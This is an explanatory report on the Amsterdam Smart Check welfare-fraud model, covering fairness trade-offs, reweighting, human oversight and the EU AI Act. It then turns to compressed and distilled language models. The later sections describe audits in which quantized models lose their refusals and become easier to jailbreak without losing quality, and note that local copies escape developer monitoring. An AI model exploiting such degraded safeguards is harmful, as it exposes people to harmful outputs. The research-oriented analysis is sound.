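| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged / all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The false positive rate is 100% minus specificity, and the false discovery rate is 100% minus positive predictive value, both calculated separately for each group.

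Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so no group should bear more of that burden than another. The city thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also more practical, because officials can calculate it from the flagged cases and the total number of applicants. To calculate the false positive rate, they would have to know how many of the unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong.

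Two of these measures can conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants each, and 40 people in group A and 20 in group B need investigating. The model flags 40 people in A and 20 in B, and half of the flags in each group are wrong. The false discovery rate is 50% in both groups, but 20 people in A face a needless investigation, compared with only 10 in B.

Suppose the city makes the model stricter about flagging people in group A, so that it flags 26 of them, 16 rightly and 10 wrongly. The burden is then equal, with 10 people wrongly flagged in each group. But 38% of the flags in A are wrong, compared with 50% in B. Honest applicants in A also still run a greater risk, since the model wrongly flags 10 of 60 in A and 10 of 80 in B.

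The conflict follows from a simple identity:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

If a model flags one group more often, it cannot equalise both the false positive share and the false discovery rate unless it makes no false flags. Flagging both groups equally often would let it equalise both, but the false positive rates would then differ if more people in one group need investigating. The model therefore cannot achieve equality on every measure at once, though a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates this when it says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

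No formula determines which measure the law requires. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) reports that lawyers and data scientists often remain unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

### Reweighting the training data

By the city's chosen measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also run the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found them biased against women and Dutch nationals instead.

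To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. A standard way to do this, called reweighting, compares the number of cases of each kind with the number there would be if group and label were unrelated:

weight = expected number of cases / actual number of cases

Suppose the records hold 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. If nationality and label were unrelated, each group would have 50 applicants with that label. Each labelled Western case therefore gets a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each labelled non-Western case gets 50/60, or 0.83. For the remaining cases, the weights are 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western applicants. After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model is less likely to treat signs of a non-Western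 nationality as signs of error. Amsterdam's weights rose and fell for the same groups as in this example.

When the city retrained the model, most of the nationality gap disappeared. Internal tests suggested that the retrained model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap in false positive rate between parents and other applicants grew. The gap in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

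Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of broad groups can hide unequal treatment within them. Suppose the model wrongly flags 15 of 100 Dutch men, 5 of 100 Dutch women, 5 of 100 migrant men and 15 of 100 migrant women. Men and women then have the same rate, 20 in 200, and so do Dutch people and migrants. Yet migrant women are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as migrant men. The city could also test these smaller groups, but the fewer people in each group, the less certain the results.

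### The live pilot

The pilot ran for several months in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the exact dates. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. According to the journalists, investigations increased, although the aim was to reduce them, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The model also became biased again, this time in the opposite direction.

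| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without, a comparison the city had not made.

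The likelihood that chance explains the gap between women and men depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 50 men and 61 women, the 22% gap could easily be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the percentage gap would be the same, but chance would be a much less likely explanation.

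Openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether a person reviewed the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article says so, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison has to use caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. The evidence that the model was no better than caseworkers is therefore weaker than the evidence that the city could not show it to be fair.

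### Why the earlier fairness did not last

The excess of flags is the easier problem to explain. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If the frequency of errors is the only difference between the training data and live use (the label shift described earlier), a simple correction applies:

true odds = model's odds × (odds in live use / odds in training)

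A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If cases worth investigating make up 50% of the training data but 7% of cases in use, the true odds are 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096, a probability of 9%. The 7% is a rough guide, since caseworkers miss some errors and suspect some honest people. Still, a threshold that seemed to require a probability above 50% may have required a much lower one. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

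They found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. A fairness result depends on the applicants as well as the model. Suppose a model flags everyone with unexplained bank deposits. In the old data, 20 of 100 Dutch applicants and 20 of 100 non-Dutch applicants have such deposits, and 10 in each group turn out to have a good explanation, so the false positive share is 10% for both. A year later, more Dutch freelancers with irregular but honest incomes apply. Now 32 of 100 Dutch applicants have unexplained deposits, and 20 of them have a good explanation, while nothing changes in the other group. The false positive share for Dutch applicants is now 20%, although the model still applies the same rule to everyone.

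Reweighting could reverse a bias, though the published results do not show whether this happened here. Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, so the new weights could change only how it treated inputs correlated with nationality, such as the number of addresses. If those inputs described different people in 2023, the correction would lower the scores of the wrong applicants or lower them too far. Retraining can also change a model's behaviour in ways that test scores do not reveal, as the work on underspecification found.

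The labels in the pilot also came from people, the city staff who decided whether each flagged application had been flagged correctly. The city's own test had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and the pilot showed a bias in the same direction. It is hard to say whether the model, the applicants or the reviewers had changed.

### The decision to stop

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had objected long before the pilot. It first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021 and called for the project to end in March 2022. Its members argued that the model infringed people's rights, that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some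 other inputs but continued the project.

De Zwart agreed with the council that better engineering could not fix the idea. He questioned whether a government should use past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and suggested building a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Amnesty International (2023) also considers it practically impossible to build algorithmic systems free of bias.

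Officials compared the model with the caseworkers, who were already biased. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was encouraged that the city had measured bias in both and found the reweighted model fairer in tests. In October 2023 the city government wrote that giving up algorithms was neither possible nor desirable, in part because they can help officials give more uniform reasons for decisions (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

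This is a serious objection to stopping, because the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back was itself a decision. Anke van der Vliet, one of the council members, said they had always considered the old process discriminatory. They wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the paperwork and its distrust of claimants instead.

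Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), which advises on a similar model in Rotterdam, however, accepts profiling under strict conditions. It allows more profiling when reviews aim to help people than when they start from suspicion. This distinction matters for Amsterdam, which wanted to prevent debt but still sent flagged applicants to investigators who could inspect their bank records and homes.

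Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because he could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. He later said an algorithm with enormous bias would have been very hard for him to justify politically. De Koning's team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city council agreed to the decision in April 2024. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

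### Human review as a legal safeguard

On paper, Smart Check had extensive human oversight. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, after the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision on the benefit. Staff received training and written instructions against automation bias. The city could therefore state that the model made no automated decisions, which matters because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

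Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such oversight can fail to help and can also do harm. He uses "human oversight" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a person's judgement when an individual decision is made. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials must have discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

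Green argues in two steps, starting with evidence that people are poor at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Besides the evidence on automation bias, he cites London police officers who judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. People who do overrule an algorithm often make things worse. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and some studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations do not reliably help either, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong advice more. This is a reason to doubt the benefits of an explainable model like Smart Check.

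Second, if people believe that a human reviewer will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a system that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon, and can blame the reviewer when the system fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of its algorithm for sorting job seekers, but called it just a second opinion when critics objected.

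The empirical step is open to challenge, partly from evidence that Green cites. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. In some experiments, people made better decisions when they were asked for a preliminary judgement before seeing the advice. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, too, radiologists chose not to recall most of the women whom the software rated as extra-high risk. Those radiologists had long training, though, and later tests would show whether most of their recalls were right, whereas a welfare reviewer may never learn about an error in an application that nobody investigated. Green accepts that better designs could help but doubts that they can solve the problem, because judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

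He proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not start using the algorithm until it had democratic approval.

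The Amsterdam case partly supports Green's argument. The tests, the clients' criticism and a politician's decision stopped Smart Check, rather than an employee who overruled a flag. But elected council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and the Participation Council could only advise. Under Green's rules, the model might never have reached live applicants.

The case also shows a weakness in relying on approval beforehand. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project, and the reweighted model had passed its main fairness test. The reversed bias appeared only when the model was used on new applicants. Green's burden of proof also applies only to the algorithm, so a biased human process can continue without anyone having to justify it.

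### Oversight and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act combines review of individual outputs with monitoring of the whole system. Its strictest general duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the list would probably cover a model like Smart Check.

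Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is working abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

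These rules are more specific than most of the policies in Green's survey, but they mainly cover what an overseer is able to do. An overseer with all these powers can still agree with a wrong flag. Smart Check already had trained reviewers who could reject its flags, but they could not have seen from single applications that the model was treating groups unequally.

Article 72, on post-market monitoring, is closer to what exposed the problem in Amsterdam. It requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime and checking whether the system still complies with the Act. Because Amsterdam had built Smart Check for its own use, it would have been both provider and deployer, and would have had to monitor its own system.

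The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Article 14 and the definition of a high-risk system. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems, so in practice it is postponed too.

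A system already in use before the new dates is generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. The rules are stricter for public authorities, which the original Act required to bring their older systems into compliance by August 2030.

Under the amendments, providers also no longer have to follow a European Commission template for their monitoring plans, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). More organisations may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency that leaves such characteristics out of its model still needs them to check whether the model treats groups equally. The Act does not specify which fairness measure the agency should use, or how large a gap between groups should stop it from using the system.

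## Language models compressed to fit smaller machines

Amsterdam retrained Smart Check before the live pilot and tested the new version for bias. People also often change language models between testing and use by compressing them, but they may repeat only some of the original tests on the smaller copy.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer has to read nearly all of the model's weights, or parameters. A model with 27 billion weights normally takes up 54 GB, too much for a phone or most laptops.

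Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, but a compressed copy can lose much of this behaviour while keeping most of its general ability. Anyone who makes a smaller copy will probably check that it still writes well and answers questions correctly. Refusals need a separate check, which developers do by measuring the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines to answer.

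### Rounding the weights

Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization replaces it with a small integer and keeps one shared scale for each group of weights. With 4 bits, the integer can run from −7 to 7, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a scale that fits the largest weight in the group: s = max |w| / 7
2. Divide each weight by the scale and round to the nearest integer: q = round(w / s)
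3. When the model runs, restore an approximate weight: ŵ = s × q

Suppose a group has four weights, the largest of which is 0.70. The scale is then 0.10.

| Original weight | w / s | Stored integer | Restored from 4 bits | Restored from 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.29 |

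The last column shows a 1-bit version, which is much cruder because it stores only the sign of each weight. Every weight becomes plus or minus the scale, which here is the average absolute value of the four weights.

With 4 bits, the error is never more than half the scale, but one large weight increases the scale for the whole group. If the first weight were 2.10, the scale would be 0.30, and both 0.11 and −0.04 would round to zero. Software therefore uses small groups, often of 128 weights. A 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights adds 16/128, or 0.125, bits per weight.

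The memory a model needs is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes.

| Format | Calculation for 27 billion weights | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 27 billion × 16 / 8 | 54 GB |
| 4 bits plus scales | 27 billion × 4.125 / 8 | 13.9 GB |
| 1 bit plus scales | 27 billion × 1.125 / 8 | 3.8 GB |

### Choosing which errors to accept

The effect of a rounding error in a weight depends on the input that the weight multiplies. Suppose the four weights multiply inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 10, and the model adds up the results. The total is 0.09 with the original weights and 0.50 with the 4-bit ones. Nearly all of the error comes from the smallest weight, because it multiplies the largest input.

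GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, take this into account. Both run sample texts through the model and try to keep each layer's output close to the original:

minimise the average of (output with original weights − output with rounded weights)²

AWQ protects weights that have large inputs. It might multiply the fourth weight by 4 before rounding and divide its input by 4 to compensate. The weight becomes −0.16, which rounds to −0.20, and the total error falls from 0.41 to 0.09. GPTQ rounds the weights one at a time and, after each, adjusts the remaining weights to cancel the error. If it rounded the fourth weight, −0.04, to zero first, it would lower the others to make up for the missing −0.4.

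Pruning, which removes weights, involves a similar choice. A rule based on size alone would remove −0.04, while one that also accounts for the inputs would remove 0.11, which contributes least to the output. Removing scattered weights saves memory only if the software can skip the gaps, so engineers sometimes remove whole rows or layers, which usually reduces accuracy more. Distillation avoids the choice by training a new, smaller model.

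None of these rules gives an error that turns a refusal into an answer more weight than any other error of the same size. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that this is why a quantized model can become much less safe while still predicting ordinary text well.

### Bonsai 27B

On 14 July 2026 PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, released Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, the smallest version stores each weight as either the positive or the negative of a shared scale value, which reduces the model from 54 GB to 3.9 GB. A larger "ternary" version also allows zero and takes 5.9 GB in theory. *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* gives the actual size as about 7.2 GB, because current software stores each three-way value in two bits.

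An iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets one app use about 6 GB, so only the 1-bit version fits. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text. For the ternary version, PrismML measured about 1.3 GB of extra memory at 4,000 tokens and 7.5 GB at 100,000 tokens, or about 3 GB at 100,000 tokens with the working memory compressed. If the 1-bit version needs the same amount, it would use 5.2 GB in total at 4,000 tokens and nearly 7 GB at 100,000 tokens, even with compression. The phone therefore probably can't use the full 262,000 tokens that the model supports.

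PrismML tested both versions on 15 benchmarks.

| Ability | Original | Ternary | 1-bit | Points lost by 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 13.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| Knowledge | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 9.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 6.8 |
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 3.6 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 8.9 |

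PrismML describes the 1-bit result as retaining 90% of the original's performance, but the shortfall from a perfect score grew from 15 points to 24. The company also says that tool use stays within a few points of the original, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 14 points. Tool use is very important for PrismML's main proposed application, agents that make hundreds of model calls in a row, because an early mistake can spoil the later steps.

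A model compressed to fewer bits can outperform one that keeps more. In PrismML's tests, a conventional "4-bit" build of the same model, which actually averages 5.2 bits and takes 17.6 GB, scored 84.99, almost the same as the original. A conventional "2-bit" build of 9.4 GB scored 72.7, less than the much smaller 1-bit Bonsai. The 2-bit build's score fell only from 93.4 to 88.9 on a broad knowledge test but from 93.3 to 57.5 on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, so someone who tried only a few factual questions could have missed the loss. PrismML (2026) says it trained the Bonsai models on Google's chips, which suggests that it did more than round the existing weights.

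Outside testing has been informal. In *Qwen3.6 27B Binary/Ternary release by Prism-ML*, on an NVIDIA developer forum, a user compared both versions with a 4-bit Gemma 4 model of 12 billion weights and found Gemma faster and better. The same user preferred the 1-bit version's answers to the ternary version's, the reverse of PrismML's ranking. *Bonsai-27B for hipfire (.hfq)*, a repackaged copy for AMD graphics chips, supports PrismML's ranking with measurements showing that the ternary version predicts text slightly better. On the page for PrismML's *Bonsai-27B-gguf*, a user reported that the ternary version's Russian had deteriorated severely and that it slipped into English. PrismML's benchmarks would not have detected this, because none of them tests Russian, and none measures refusals.

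### An audit of 51 versions

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tested whether good scores on ordinary tasks can justify skipping safety tests. It covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families with between one and seven billion weights each. Six of the combinations were baselines, mostly the 16-bit originals. Another 34 were in GGUF, a file format popular on personal computers, at levels from about eight bits (Q8_0) to two (Q2_K). The last 11 were 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ.

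Each version answered about 735 prompts that tested quality, including summaries, questions and coding tasks, and 468 that tested safety. The safety prompts covered refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal), truthfulness and social bias. Kadadekar called a version a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than two percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least ten. For a near-hidden danger, the limit on quality loss was five points. Nine versions were hidden dangers and one was a near-hidden danger.

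| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
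| Mistral 7B (near-hidden) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions lost safety in a way that an ordinary quality check would have missed. Both versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost quality as well as safety, so the check would have caught them. The GGUF formats with five or more bits held up best.

| Format | Versions | Hidden dangers | Rejected after safety tests | Largest change in refusal rate, by judge model |
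|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus 1 near | 3 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 points |

Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest level that held up in this study, but still recommends testing each model.

The largest losses are so far past the cut-off that its exact position doesn't matter, but the smaller ones are less certain. Three of the ten cases are within 2.3 points of the cut-off, and the Q3_K_S case depends on how refusals are counted. Its refusal rate fell by 13.6 points on the direct measure, but when a language model judged the answers, no change in that format exceeded 8.2 points.

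The comparison between formats is also uncertain because Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in others, and combined earlier GGUF results with newer runs. It would be strange for compression to improve quality by eight points. Differences between the programs, such as how they format prompts, could account for some of the gap.

A second finding was that, for all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would show the same pattern for a given pairing only about 3% of the time. Kadadekar also gives more weight to the hidden-danger cases.

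Automated judges labelled the answers, and no person checked the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first judge, Gemma 3, on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten cases changed category. This makes an error specific to one judge less likely, but two language models can make the same mistakes. One independent researcher did the audit. The models were small and mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the safety tests used single prompts in English, so the audit doesn't show what happens to a much larger model or in a long conversation.

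Kadadekar looked inside the models for a quicker warning sign and found little. Quantization disturbed neurons linked to safety 1.39 times as much as others, but in safe and dangerous versions alike. The wording of refusals was more useful. A normal model tends to open its refusals with the same few phrases, while the dangerous versions had more varied openings and longer refusals. A score based on these changes flagged all ten dangerous versions for further testing and cleared 23 of the other 35. However, Kadadekar had tuned the score on these same versions, and using it still requires giving the model harmful requests and collecting the answers.

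### Other tests of compressed models

Later tests on newer models found smaller effects, especially with AWQ. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts per benchmark. Plain 4-bit rounding raised the model's rate of compliance with requests for deception from 42.7% to 53.7%. Its compliance with other harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, which could be chance. With AWQ, compliance rose by 2.7 points for deception and fell by 3.7 points for the other requests. Results with 8 bits were similarly mixed. On multiple-choice tests, safety-related scores fell no more than general ones, so a team that used only such tests would have missed the increase in compliance.

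A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, did much worse with plain 4-bit rounding, fulfilling 77.6% of harmful requests, up from 56.7%. However, 42% of its answers to those requests were repetitive nonsense, so some of the apparent compliance may have been harmless. Its score on a coding test also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. A quality check would have caught this general breakdown.

Llama 3 8B provides clearer evidence that quantization can harm safety more than general ability. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that quantizing its weights to 4 bits nearly doubled the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test, from 10.7% to 21.0%, while average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks fell only from 67.8% to 65.3%. When they instead added a small amount of random noise to the original weights, ordinary accuracy fell slightly more than it did with quantization, but the success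 rate of harmful requests rose only to 14.7%.

Medical tests show a similar mismatch between ability and safety. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B best kept its accuracy on one set of medical exam questions at 4 bits but had the largest drop in refusals of harmful medical requests, 17.8%. Two attempts to repair the damage restored accuracy on one exam but lowered it on another in four of the five models.

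Some research finds little harm or even a benefit. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work by Junyuan Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes earlier results for quantization after training as mixed. Kumar and colleagues found that moderate quantization could make a model harder to jailbreak, while heavier quantization made it more vulnerable. The same review cites evidence that the effects on larger models vary less between methods. The audit's worst results came from a model with one billion weights, so they may overstate the risk for large models.

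These results suggest that the number of bits is a poor guide to safety, since Q4_K_M, AWQ, GPTQ and plain rounding all use roughly four bits but differed widely in their effects. The results do not support a rule that 4-bit models are unsafe, because the effect depends on both the method and the model. Bonsai is far from the tested cases, with about one bit per weight and extra training. The review of earlier work reports that training a model to cope with low precision tends to weaken safety more than rounding its weights after training.

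### Preserving refusals during compression

One remedy is to strengthen the model's refusals before quantizing it. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B about 19 minutes of extra safety training, and the success rate of harmful requests after 4-bit quantization fell from 21.0% to 9.0%. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 65.3% to 62.7%. They then added the step their paper proposes, which makes small random changes to the weights and adjusts the model so that its safety depends less on their exact values. The success rate stayed at 9.0% and two other measures improved modestly, so most of the improvement came from ordinary safety training. They did not measure whether the model had also started to refuse harmless requests.

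Another approach is to change the goal of quantization, which is usually to keep the compressed model's outputs close to the original's. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* adds the goal of making the compressed model more like the version with safety training and less like the earlier version without it. The paper reports better safety than standard methods in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models at 4 bits, with no loss of general ability. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* instead proposes protecting the weights that matter most for fairness and safety.

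When a company trains a safe model further on its own data, the model may stop refusing some harmful requests, even if the data are harmless. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair this damage. They choose the quantization settings so that harmless prompts produce nearly the same internal signals as before, while the signals from harmful prompts move away from the harmless ones. In one test where a fifth of the company's training data was malicious, the repair lowered the model's harmful score, a measure of unsafe answers, from 51.0% to 11.0% and hardly changed its accuracy. The repair takes under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. But the main tests used 8 bits, where rounding itself does little harm, so they do not show that Q-realign can undo the damage from 4-bit rounding.

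### Running a model on the user's device

A compressed language model can run on the user's own phone or laptop, where it works without a connection and can keep private documents on the device. With a hosted model, the user's prompts are sent to the operator's computers. The privacy benefit of running a model locally also depends on the app, because an agent that searches the web or sends an email still passes information to other companies.

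The user also pays no fee per token. PrismML says running an agent for a hundred steps therefore costs nothing extra, but on a phone it takes time and battery power. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports that the 1-bit version generates about 11 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, and that a full charge would last about 67,000 tokens. If each of the hundred steps took 1,000 tokens, the task would need about two and a half hours and more than one full charge. The chip also slowed slightly after about five minutes of continuous use.

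In exchange, the developer loses most of its means of noticing a failure. The company behind a hosted model can log its use, count refusals, compare them from week to week, and run a separate filter over prompts and answers. The developer of a downloaded model can normally do none of this. If a compressed version stopped refusing a certain kind of request, the developer would learn of it only from outside tests or from complaints like the one about Bonsai's Russian, and people who want harmful answers have little reason to complain.

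The developer also cannot withdraw the model. An operator can replace a faulty hosted model for everyone at once, but deleting PrismML's Bonsai files would not affect copies that people already have, and the licence lets anyone keep, change and redistribute them. PrismML's page for the ternary version showed 509,093 downloads in a month, and the page for LM Studio Community's *Bonsai 27B GGUF*, a repackaged copy of the 1-bit version, showed 490,222. Some of these may be repeat or automated downloads.

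Other people can also compress an open model again with a method of their choice, so the version on a user's laptop may be one that nobody has tested for safety. Some users benefit from the lack of central control because no operator can change the model without their knowledge. A hospital could keep using the exact copy it had validated, whereas the Scottish screening service's X-ray software was upgraded during the study period.

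How much control is lost depends on who distributes the model. The Decoder reported that, according to the company's chief executive, Apple and others were testing PrismML's models. A phone maker that built such a model into its system could send out corrections and include a filter on the device. It could also ask users for permission to collect failure reports, though users would lose some privacy. A developer that only publishes the files can also include a filter, but users can remove it.

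Testing before release therefore matters more for a downloadable model than for a hosted one, and the time and hardware it requires are a weak reason to skip it. Kadadekar generated the safety answers for all 51 versions in about 35 hours on a laptop and a rented graphics card, or roughly 40 minutes per version.

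## Language models trained to imitate larger ones

Unlike quantization, distillation trains a new model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers use it to make small versions of large chatbots, and Waymo uses it for the driving models in its taxis. The student may not learn behavior the developer needs, such as the teacher's refusals of harmful requests. It may also acquire traits the developer didn't intend to pass on, even when nobody can find signs of them in the training data.

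### Softened probabilities

To choose the next token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(s_i / T) / (sum of e^(s_j / T) over all tokens j)

Here s_i is the score of token i, and T is a number called the temperature. Suppose the text so far is "The doctor prescribed", and the teacher scores only three words.

| | "antibiotics" (score 5) | "rest" (score 2) | "flowers" (score 0) |
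|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Temperature 4 | 56.9% | 26.9% | 16.3% |

The order stays the same, but at the higher temperature the two less likely words get a much larger share of the probability. A student trained on these probabilities can learn that "rest" is a more sensible continuation than "flowers". An ordinary training text would contain only the word its author wrote.

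The standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, combines the true answer with the teacher's probabilities. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gives it in this form:

loss = (error on the true answer) + λ × T² × (gap between teacher and student at temperature T)

The gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all tokens of p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student). It is zero when the two agree. The number λ sets how much weight the teacher's probabilities get, and T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

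Suppose a student gives "antibiotics" a score of 5 but swaps the other two, with 0 for "rest" and 2 for "flowers". If the true word is "antibiotics", the student's error on it is −ln(0.946), or 0.055, the same as the teacher's, so the first term doesn't penalize the swap. The gap at temperature 4 is 0.053, or 0.85 after multiplying by 16, so the second term pushes the student to correct the swap.

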